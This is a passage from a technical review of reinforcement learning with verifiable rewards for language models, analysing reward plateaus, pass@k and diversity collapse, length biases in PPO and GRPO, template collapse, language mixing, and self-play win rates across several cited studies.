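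A wrong training signal doesn't always do this much harm. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a model on single problems with rewards based on its own confidence. The highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, yet the model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. With only two test problems, this result shows little more than that such improvement is possible.

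### How much of it was formatting

The untrained model often failed to put its answer in the box where the grading program looks for it. To see how much of the gain this could explain, Wang and colleagues rewarded every response from which the program could extract an answer, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this format reward raised the six-benchmark average from 17.6 to 29.2. Rewarding the correct answer instead raised it to 35.0. Training could therefore produce about two thirds of the gain without any information about correctness.

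Wang and colleagues got some of the gain without training by putting the sail problem and the model's own solution into the prompt as a worked example. This raised the average to 25.5. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 22.4 to 37.4, compared with 40.2 after one-example training.

Formatting is a much weaker explanation for the late gain. The table shows the run's progress on the sail problem. For the last column, a second language model judged whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, boxed or not.

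| Step | Responses with a box | MATH-500, grading program | MATH-500, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0 | 74.6 |

The share of responses with a box peaked at step 60 and then fell slightly, while accuracy rose another 4.2 points, or 21 of 500 problems. This is decent evidence that the policy improved at something other than using the box, though not necessarily at mathematics. About 40% of the untrained model's responses to these problems ended in repetition, and learning to stop in time would also raise accuracy in both columns.

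Held-out performance also depended on the content of the training problem. When Wang and colleagues trained on the cube root alone, without the reasoning about the sail, the best average was 30.0, barely above the average for the format reward. They suspect that the full problem lets the policy vary its reasoning more after training accuracy saturates.

### Why this is probably not grokking

In *grokking*, a network memorizes its training data while doing badly on test data, then suddenly does well on the test data after much more training. The one-example result resembles grokking, which earlier work found depends strongly on regularization such as weight decay. Wang and colleagues reject grokking as the explanation because removing weight decay made almost no difference, and training with only weight decay and a KL penalty did nothing useful. The most relevant run for the late gain used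 only the reward and the entropy bonus, and it did at least as well as the run with all four terms.

The ablation is a weaker test of grokking in general. At this learning rate, weight decay shrinks the parameters by less than 0.02% over the whole run, so removing it could hardly have mattered. The shape of the curve is better evidence against grokking, since most of the held-out improvement came before saturation and the rest was gradual.

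### Other models gain less

Some models do not keep improving on held-out problems after training accuracy reaches its ceiling. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started to degrade before step 200 in almost all their setups. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse after about 100 steps when trained on one example, but kept improving for longer when trained on four or sixteen.

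Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, measured late gains more systematically. They defined saturation as the first step at which training reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run, then recorded how much the score improved before and after that step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on eight problems, saturated at step 302. It gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before saturation and at most 1.5 after. A general-purpose Qwen model of the same size gained 32.1 points before and 0.9 after. The largest late gain in their main comparison was 7.1 points, for a Llama model trained on graph puzzles that saturated after only 29 steps.

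Rahman and colleagues may have seen smaller late gains on mathematics than Wang and colleagues because the objective Rahman's group gives has a KL penalty but no entropy bonus. The strict definition of saturation Rahman's group uses also counts more of the improvement as part of the earlier phase.

Rahman and colleagues found that the time to saturation helps predict generalization. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 steps on the eight mathematics problems, far sooner than either Qwen model, and gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500. They attribute this to memorization, because the model's reasoning often did not support its correct answers. Reaching the ceiling quickly is therefore a mildly bad sign for held-out performance.

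### Training reward can also rise while held-out accuracy stalls

In the same study, Wang and colleagues observed the reverse when they trained on 1,209 problems. Test performance did not improve significantly after step 1,000 and began to drop while training accuracy was still rising, and training accuracy had not saturated after 2,000 steps. Training on the 1,209 problems also lowered accuracy on an easy science test from 48.0% to 42.2%, whereas training on the geometry problem alone raised it to 55.8%.

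Training reward can be just as unhelpful for comparing runs. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) originally set out to find which problems make good training data. They identified 46 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that seemed especially important for reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then ranked about 17,000 problems by how strongly each one activated these heads. They trained the model on several subsets of the data for 1,000 steps, with three to five seeds.

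| Training data | Reward at step 1,000 | Grade-school mathematics | Minerva (undergraduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems selected for how well their reward histories match overall learning | 0.775 | 85.4% | 21.2% |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.8% | 19.6% |
| Tenth with the strongest activation | 0.362 | 84.3% | 20.8% |
| Tenth with the weakest activation | 0.265 | 85.8% | 22.5% |
| All problems | 0.200 | 83.7% | 17.5% |

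The correlation between training reward and held-out accuracy was −0.18 across all runs and +0.03 across the averages for the seven training conditions.

In Chen and colleagues' results, training on all problems gave a lower reward than the condition they describe as lowest, and the worst Minerva score in the table. This contradicts their claim that the condition with the lowest reward generalized best. The correlation across conditions is +0.03, but with only seven points, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.74 to +0.77. Reward levels on different training sets partly reflect how hard the problems are, so we shouldn't expect them to show which of the resulting models is better. The result is mainly a reason not to compare the heights of reward plateaus across datasets. It doesn't show whether a rise in reward predicts a rise in held-out accuracy *within* a run.

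*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compares two training strategies and finds that the one with the higher training reward did only marginally better on the test set.

### Accuracy over many attempts

Even flat held-out accuracy can hide a change in the range of problems a policy can solve. Researchers measure this range with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

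$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which equals the expected reward when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. When $k$ is large, pass@k is close to 1 for any problem the policy solves even occasionally.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average chance of solving a problem is 26% with one attempt (pass@1) and nearly 100% with 256 attempts (pass@256). If training changes the two success rates to 95% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 48%, but pass@256 drops to about 61%.

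*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about nine percentage points. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

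Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones. The base model could also solve almost all of the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses to two of the competition problems.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also did better on programming tasks, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible. Reduced entropy explains only part of the trained model's lower pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base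 model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### A flat score with a shrinking range

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* provides the clearest example on a plateau. It followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over a training set. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two held-out benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This 4.6-point drop is only slightly larger than the four points needed to distinguish a change from noise under the earlier estimate for 128 attempts, but the same pattern recurs with other algorithms and benchmarks.

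The paper's explanation starts from the slope of pass@k, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For a problem that the policy never solves, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@256 by about 256 times as much. At $p = 1/8$, the slope is less than a trillionth. When a group of eight rollouts contains a success, further training on that problem can therefore hardly raise pass@256, but it can make other solutions rarer. Such training also takes up a growing share of the run, as problems with seven or eight successes out of eight went from 16.0% of the training weight at first to 64.3% by the end.

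This argument relies on equating one success in eight with a success rate of 1/8, which can be badly wrong. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% still has a success in about 0.8% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 23%. Reinforcing such a lucky success would widen the range of problems the model can solve. But these successes probably account for a small share of updates, so the claim about *most* updates seems safe.

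The paper also disputes the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing new. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Luck could explain some of the gains, because a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 46% of the time and may then succeed when tested again.

In a separate experiment, training only on problems where all eight rollouts failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which gave these tied groups a training signal by lowering the probability of the sampled mistakes and raising that of other outputs. A weighting method based on the same idea matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, with some loss in pass@1. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 37.1%,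 compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the missing signal to unsolved problems, and argues that training on problems in a planned order can supply it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) cites further work in which carefully structured training expanded the range of solvable problems. The debate has therefore shifted from whether RLVR can expand that range to whether the standard recipe does. On the evidence so far, the standard recipe usually shrinks it.

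### The theory of coverage collapse

A theory from 2026 offers one account of how a policy can lose solutions that its base model had. In the problem that Huang and colleagues constructed for *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, described earlier, the best response nearly disappears while reward rises. They measure this loss by *response coverage*,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right],$$

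where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of optimal responses to prompt $x$. For a single prompt, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is the expected number of attempts until the policy produces an optimal response, so a lower value is better. In their example it starts at six or less. Before the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward and stays there, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ has to grow to the order of $\exp(c/\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ for some constant $c$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to a quarter doubles the exponent. The required number of training steps grows at least in proportion to this peak.

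A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and a weak penalty has no noticeable effect until the optimal response has become extremely rare. Huang and colleagues prove that *reference resets* avoid the problem in simplified versions of common algorithms that train only a final layer on top of fixed features. With resets, the algorithm uses a stronger penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the policy moves in short stages and keeps its coverage. ProRL, the recipe behind the saturated model that Zeng and colleagues continued to train, already used such resets.

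The theory does not directly explain the results of Yue and colleagues. In the constructed example, probability moves to responses that are good but not optimal, which requires more than two levels of reward. With rewards of only 0 and 1, every rewarded response is optimal, so the expected reward on a prompt equals the probability of an optimal response. Coverage on a single prompt therefore cannot get worse while expected reward rises. The losses in pass@256 must have another cause, such as interference between prompts that share parameters, or sampling noise that eliminates rare solutions.

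The experiments agree with the theory about the KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

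## Response length and reasoning style after accuracy levels off

Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so two policies can be equally accurate while one writes ten times as much text as the other. Response length and style can therefore change a lot while accuracy stays flat, and several studies have investigated why.

### Longer responses under a constant reward

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling. They report that every response earned the same reward of −0.5, so the reward did not favor any response over another. The responses still grew longer as the training loss fell.

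They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which differs from GRPO in training a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. Let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens and final reward $r$. The prediction error is $\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ for every token except the last, where it is $r - V(s_{T-1})$. The advantage of a token adds up the errors from that point on and gives less weight to later ones:

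$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is usually 0.95. Suppose the critic predicts 0 at every token, as an untrained critic roughly does. The only error is then the −0.5 at the end. The last token, which ends the response, gets an advantage of −0.5, while a token 20 places earlier gets −0.18 and one 100 places earlier gets −0.003. Stopping therefore looks worse than continuing, because every extra token postpones the penalty and reduces its effect on earlier tokens. A wrong prediction combined with $\lambda < 1$ thus pushes the policy in a consistent direction, whereas the wrong baseline in the earlier example of two equally good answers caused a random walk.

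Fatemi and colleagues describe the effect through the average loss per token. They prove that for $\lambda < 1$ and long responses, this loss is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{-R}{(1-\lambda)\,T}, \qquad \text{where } R = r - V(s_{T-1}).$$

The error in this estimate is at most of order $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on how much the critic's prediction changes from one token to the next.

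A failed response adds a positive loss and a successful one adds a negative loss, and both shrink in magnitude as the response gets longer. With $R = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimated loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the reward arrives only at the end and that $R$ has the same sign as $r$. Its guarantee is weak for long responses. At 10,000 tokens, the estimate exceeds its error bound only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.00005. The real error is probably much smaller than the bound, since rises and falls in the prediction mostly cancel.

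Fatemi and colleagues consider the correlation between loss and length direct evidence that minimizing the loss made the responses longer. This claim is too strong, because $T$ is in the denominator of the loss, so longer responses would lower the loss no matter what had made them longer. A better argument uses the last token's advantage, which shows how an update changes the probability of stopping.

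The reward scheme is unlikely to have caused the lengthening. It gave −1 to responses without a boxed answer, so if any responses reached the 20,000-token context limit before answering, the penalty would have favored shorter ones. The loss formula is therefore the best explanation, although the evidence comes from one small experiment.

### Would an accurate critic remove the effect?

If the critic predicted −0.5 at every token, every prediction error would be zero. Every advantage would then be zero too, and the reward part of the update would vanish at any response length. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that $R$ has the same sign as $r$, and an exact critic makes $R$ zero.

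Fatemi and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the critic settles somewhere between zero and the true value, because its predictions start near zero and a penalty keeps each new version close to the previous one. But such a penalty only slows learning. Once the critic stops changing, the penalty is zero, and any remaining prediction error would make it change again. On four problems with a constant reward, the critic should eventually learn to predict −0.5, and the pressure toward longer responses should fade.

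The critic's prediction just before the end of a response matters most for the decision to stop, and the critic probably learns it fastest because the reward arrives at the end. Plotting that prediction alongside response length would show whether responses stop getting longer once the critic is accurate.

In ordinary training, the effect could last much longer. A critic that can't predict which problems the policy will fail outputs roughly the average reward for every problem. If that average is 0.25, every failure has $R = -0.75$ and every success has $R = +0.75$, however long training continues. Failures then push toward longer responses and successes toward shorter ones, even though the critic is right on average.

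GRPO has no critic. On the same kind of unsolvable problems, all responses in each group received the same reward, so the reward signal was zero. Responses still collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, though the plot shows the *minimum* length, so perhaps only some became that short. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, suggesting that shorter responses incur less of it.

This explanation is incomplete because a KL penalty can only undo changes that something else caused. A policy that writes 80 tokens where the reference model writes thousands also differs greatly from that model, and an exact KL penalty should pull it back. With the reward at zero throughout, Adam may have turned tiny rounding errors into steps of ordinary size, but this is a guess.

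### Shorter responses at similar accuracy

PPO should favor shorter responses when the policy usually succeeds. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight problems from MATH and tested it on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
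| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because the science score improved; the three mathematics scores fell by one to three points. The researchers chose checkpoints that gave short responses at reasonable accuracy, so the table shows a favorable trade-off. Even so, a policy that loses three points of accuracy while writing less than half as much has changed far more than its accuracy suggests.

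Both the loss formula and the reward could have shortened the responses. Before training, the model's responses to MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens when correct and 11,519 when incorrect. This gap exists partly because hard problems lead to both long responses and wrong answers. But if correct responses are also shorter when the model attempts the *same* problem several times, rewarding correct answers favors shorter responses under almost any policy-gradient method. GRPO also shortened responses in a separate experiment on problems the model sometimes solved. Since GRPO has no critic and no $\lambda$, this suggests that the reward contributed.

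### How GRPO weights long and short responses

The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. Each token in a response with advantage $\hat{A}$ and length $|o|$ therefore has the weight $\hat{A}/|o|$. At an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token incorrect response and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one.

All the tokens in a response have the same weight, so if we ignore clipping, the update is the same as if the whole response had received a reward of $\hat{A}/|o|$, its advantage divided by its length in tokens. If the advantage is −1, incorrect responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens receive −0.01 and −0.001, so training favors the longer one. Correct responses of the same lengths with an advantage of +1 receive +0.01 and +0.001, so training favors the shorter one.

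Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO to correct it. Besides skipping the division by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the response's own length. They also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided by response length, although the published PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

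To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on MATH without a KL penalty. Response length at first rose with reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. When reward growth slowed, responses kept getting longer with GRPO, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On the test benchmarks, incorrect responses were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

This experiment comes close to showing length growth on a reward plateau, although reward was still rising slowly. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the length division. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduces the influence of very hard problems, which tend to have long responses. A run with only one of the two changes would show how much each contributes.

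Dividing by response length apparently matters less for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and incorrect responses and found the same performance trends with and without the length bias.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes longer responses to spreading the advantage evenly over tokens and then scaling by length. Only the scaling creates the bias toward longer responses, because giving every token the full advantage of its response is ordinary REINFORCE, which follows the reward gradient on average.

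### The objection to the length explanation

Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues consider only the denominator, and that a longer response also increases the numerator because it has more terms in the sum over tokens. Fatemi and colleagues are right about the value of the loss. Before the first update on a batch, a response with an advantage of −1 contributes a loss of 1 whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000.

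But the update follows the gradient, which can differ between responses with the same loss. If the gradients of individual tokens point in unrelated directions, their sum grows like $\sqrt{|o|}$, and dividing by $|o|$ makes the total shrink like $1/\sqrt{|o|}$. The 1,000-token error then contributes a gradient about a third as large as the 100-token one. The gap is smaller than the factor of ten for individual tokens, but the longer error is still penalized less.

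In their own argument, Fatemi and colleagues consider only the token that ends a response. Holding all earlier tokens fixed, they show that a negative advantage makes stopping at that point less likely and a positive one makes it more likely, even without the length division. This leaves out an opposing effect. Training on a failed response also makes each of its earlier tokens less likely, which raises the probability of the alternatives at those positions, including stopping.

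They also prove that the shorter of two correct responses is usually reinforced more strongly. That proof relies on the same division by length that they say Liu and colleagues misinterpret, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. *What Broke & Why*, written in 2026, still gives Liu and colleagues' explanation and recommends Dr. GRPO.

### Do correct responses have to be longer?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, make a claim that seems to contradict the length-bias explanation: GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct rollouts in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. They count every token before the end as a vote to continue and the end token as a vote to stop, each weighted by the advantage. For a group of $N$ rollouts, the total is

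$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,|a_i| = N\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}} - L_{\text{inc}}),$$

where $|a_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the average lengths of correct and incorrect rollouts. The end tokens drop out because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

The result requires binary rewards and rollouts that end on their own. A response cut off at the length limit has no end token, and because it almost always fails, it tends to discourage length. The analysis also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, which Han and colleagues set to zero in training. Most importantly, it uses a version of GRPO that gives every token in a group equal weight, as *DAPO* does, and so omits the division by response length that Liu and colleagues criticized.

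Counting votes is also crude, because a token in the middle of a word is almost no evidence of whether the policy would have stopped there. But the sign of $\Phi$ is still right in a simple model where the policy has the same small chance of stopping after every token, and we can also use that model to see what dividing by length changes.

Take a group with two correct responses of 550 tokens each and two errors of 100 and 1,900 tokens. The advantages are +1 and −1, and the errors average 1,000 tokens. With equal token weights,

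$$\Phi = 550 + 550 - 100 - 1{,}900 = -900,$$

so the update makes responses shorter. With the length division, the push on the log-odds of stopping is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{550} + \frac{1}{550} - \frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{1{,}900} \approx -0.007.$$

Stopping becomes less likely, so responses get longer, even though the errors are already nearly twice as long as the correct responses. The short error has by far the largest effect. Both papers can therefore be right about the formulas they analyze.

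In the version of GRPO that Han and colleagues describe, the reward causes responses to grow longer, because GRPO amplifies whatever relationship exists between length and correctness within groups. They conclude that lengthening can't increase the objective unless longer responses are "genuinely more often correct". But a correlation within a group is enough to make responses longer, even if the extra text doesn't help make them correct.

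When the average reward levels off at its ceiling, mixed groups become rare, so the pressure on length weakens under both versions. If the reward levels off halfway to the ceiling, many groups can stay mixed for the rest of the run, and length can keep changing in the same direction while the average reward stays flat.

The choice of training problems also affects response length. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, point out that training pipelines often discard easy problems, so the model mostly practices on problems that need long solutions and becomes generally more verbose. With dynamic sampling, the shift toward such problems can continue on a plateau as the policy saturates more prompts. The average length of training responses would then rise even if the policy's response length on each problem stayed the same. Measuring length on a fixed set of problems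 removes the effect of the changing mix.

### Fewer runaway responses after the answer

Wu (2025) looked for changes after a plateau by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model, on about 12,000 MATH problems for one pass of 93 steps. The runs used REINFORCE, GRPO or a method with a leave-one-out baseline, with four responses per problem and a limit of 1,500 tokens. In every configuration, average reward, test accuracy and pass@4 stopped improving before step 30.

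The amount of text after the boxed answer kept falling, although nothing in the training setup directly rewarded this. Most of this text came from a small share of responses that continued far past the answer, and these became rarer. Responses containing code were especially likely to run on, and they also became less common.

An average can hide such a pattern. Suppose 2% of responses continue for 1,000 tokens after the answer, and training reduces this share to 0.5%. The average excess falls from 20 tokens to 5, although 98% of responses had no excess to begin with. Even if every response that stopped running on also went from wrong to right, reward would rise by only 1.5 points. With about 512 rollouts per step and half the answers correct, sampling noise alone gives the average reward a standard error of roughly two points.

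Reward is therefore still a plausible cause. A response that continues after its answer may write a second boxed answer, which could cause the automatic check to misgrade it. Runaway responses that never reach a boxed answer always fail, and learning to avoid them could also make the policy stop sooner in other cases. The loss formula may have contributed, since Wu weighted tokens equally, which favors shorter responses when incorrect responses are longer, according to the analysis of Han and colleagues. Pure drift seems less likely, because there is no reason it would remove mainly the extreme cases. Continuing from step 30 with shuffled rewards would test whether reward is the cause.

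This was a small, informal study, with each run taking less than two and a half hours on two GPUs. Its measure of excess text leaves out responses without a boxed answer, so part of the decline could reflect a change during training in which responses contained a box. Still, the decline is mildly reassuring about edge instantiation, because extreme responses became rarer while reward looked flat.

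### Reasoning that stops depending on the problem

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a less benign change, which they call *template collapse*. The policy's reasoning still varies between attempts, but it depends less and less on the problem it is supposed to address. They express this by splitting the entropy of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

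$H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies for a single input $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it.

For example, suppose a policy faces four equally common puzzles and picks one of the same 16 stock texts at random for each. Its reasoning has 4 bits of entropy within each puzzle and no mutual information with the puzzle. Another policy picks at random from a separate set of four texts for each puzzle, so it has 2 bits of entropy within each puzzle and 2 bits of mutual information. Someone who monitored only the entropy within each puzzle would consider the first policy more varied, although its reasoning doesn't depend on the puzzle.

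The researchers measure how much the reasoning depends on the input by computing the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. They then check how often the prompt that produced the reasoning gives it the highest probability. If the reasoning has collapsed completely, this happens no more often than it would by chance.

An earlier version of the paper titled *RAGEN-v2* reports that, in training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, this retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. The tasks included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a navigation game on slippery ice. Entropy spiked in the run without any filtering, so the paper's phrase "stable entropy" isn't quite accurate for that run. But a spike doesn't suggest that the reasoning has become generic, so the usual measurements would still have missed the collapse.

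Reasoning also became steadily shorter in all eight environments the researchers examined. They interpret this as another sign of templates. Shorter reasoning could equally come from a policy that has learned to solve the tasks with less text, so the retrieval test is much better evidence of templates.

Mutual information also predicted final performance better than entropy did, with a rank correlation of +0.39 across runs, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That is still modest, so many runs with high mutual information must have performed poorly.

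### What causes the templates

RAGEN attributes template collapse to the KL penalty and entropy bonus. When rewards barely differ within a group, the reward gradient is weak and these terms dominate. They act the same way on every prompt, so the reasoning gradually loses its connection to the problem. This would make collapse a particular danger on plateaus, and RAGEN did find that more prompts had no reward variation as training progressed.

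Their measurements support only part of this explanation. They sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the other terms stayed constant. But that constant gradient was tiny, plotted on a scale of 0 to 0.1, compared with 0 to 9 for the reward gradient under GRPO and 0 to 24 under PPO. The text says the reward gradient nearly vanishes for the lowest-variance prompts, but the caption to the same plots says that substantial gradients persist there and carry almost no useful signal.

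If the caption is right, noise in the reward term is a better explanation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even tiny reward differences can produce large advantages. Two rollouts with rewards of 0.501 and 0.499 get advantages of +1 and −1, just as rollouts with rewards of 1 and 0 do. Such near-ties are possible in Sokoban because it gives partial rewards. The resulting updates would reinforce accidental features of the reasoning, causing drift even though they come from the reward term.

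Other results fit this interpretation. When the researchers varied the coefficients of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus between 0 and 0.1, entropy changed but mutual information hardly did. If those terms were the main cause, removing them should have raised mutual information a lot. Adding randomness to the environment steadily lowered it.

The proposed remedy is to train only on the prompts with the most reward variation. This raised the average of the best success rates on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO and from 67.5% to 71.2% with GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the gain was only 0.8 points. We would expect a smaller gain if the division amplifies noise, but the comparison is rough because Dr. GRPO performed badly on the navigation game for some other reason. Filtering removes both noisy reward updates and updates dominated by the KL and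 entropy terms, so its success doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Mixing languages

Some reasoning models switch between languages within a single response, which makes their reasoning harder to read. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked language mixing across the checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. On English problems from MATH-500, language mixing increased from 25% to 100% during training.

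Reward is the best explanation for the language mixing. Reward rose throughout the period, so this wasn't a plateau, and responses that mixed languages consistently scored higher than single-language responses from the same group. GRPO therefore reinforced them. Mixing may not itself have improved the reasoning, since it could accompany some other feature of successful responses, but the update would reinforce it either way.

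Once every response mixes languages, the groups contain no single-language responses for comparison, so the reward can't discourage the habit even if it has stopped being useful. An unreadable style can therefore persist on a later plateau without any further pressure toward it. By contrast, the gibberish that Wang, Yang and colleagues saw on their single training problem appeared only after training accuracy had reached its ceiling, probably with help from the entropy bonus.

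## Self-play: a constant win rate with growing strength

In *self-play*, the opponent is the policy itself or a recent copy of it, so the reward curve can stay flat however much the policy improves.

### Why the average reward cannot move

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game by a function $\phi(v,w)$, the payoff to an agent with parameters $v$ against one with parameters $w$. The payoff could be the probability that $v$ wins, minus one half. In a symmetric zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so

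$$\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v).$$

Setting $w = v$ gives $\phi(v,v) = -\phi(v,v)$, so $\phi(v,v) = 0$. An agent scores zero against itself, however strong it is.

The training update holds the opponent fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the learner's own parameters,

$$g = \nabla_v\, \phi(v,w)\,\big|_{w=v},$$

which need not be zero. By the antisymmetry above, the gradient with respect to the opponent's parameters is exactly $-g$. When both players take the same step, the payoff therefore changes at the rate $\|g\|^2 - \|g\|^2 = 0$. Under gradient flow on a fixed objective, a constant reward meant that the policy had stopped moving. In self-play that inference fails even with exact gradients, no sampling noise and no extra loss terms.

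Suppose each player has a skill $s$, and a player beats an opponent of skill $s'$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-s')}}.$$

The derivative of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the skills are equal. If the opponent is always an up-to-date copy, the win rate stays at 50% and the gradient stays at 0.25. Then $ds/dt = 0.25$ and $s = t/4$, so skill grows without limit.

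Against an opponent frozen at skill 0, the policy would follow the earlier two-response equation and reach a skill of only about 9.2 by $t = 10{,}000$, compared with 2,500 in self-play. In a real game, skill cannot rise linearly forever. Balduzzi and colleagues give a more general version in which skill is a function $f(v)$ of the network's parameters and the gradient is the slope of the logistic curve times $\nabla f$. Self-play holds the win rate at 50% whether or not skill is still rising, which keeps the first factor at its maximum. Learning therefore stops only where $\nabla f$ is zero and no small change of the parameters would raise skill.

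The draw rate is more informative than the average reward. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so their rewards never vary and the covariance formula gives a zero gradient. Two players who each win half their games also average zero, but their rewards vary as much as possible. The gradient can also be zero when rewards vary. If two players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, each wins a third of the time, and neither can gain by changing only its own play.

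### A language model playing against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models for 400 steps on a negotiation game, tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker. One model played both sides, with a prompt assigning its role, and received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The paper compared the model at three points in training with a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

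| Training step | Win rate against the copy from 16 steps earlier | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | about 16 |
| 128 | 51.7% | about 12 |
| 384 | 50.9% | about 6 |

During training, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.2 to 39.6, although the games contained no mathematics problems. The win rates alone gave little reason to expect this improvement.

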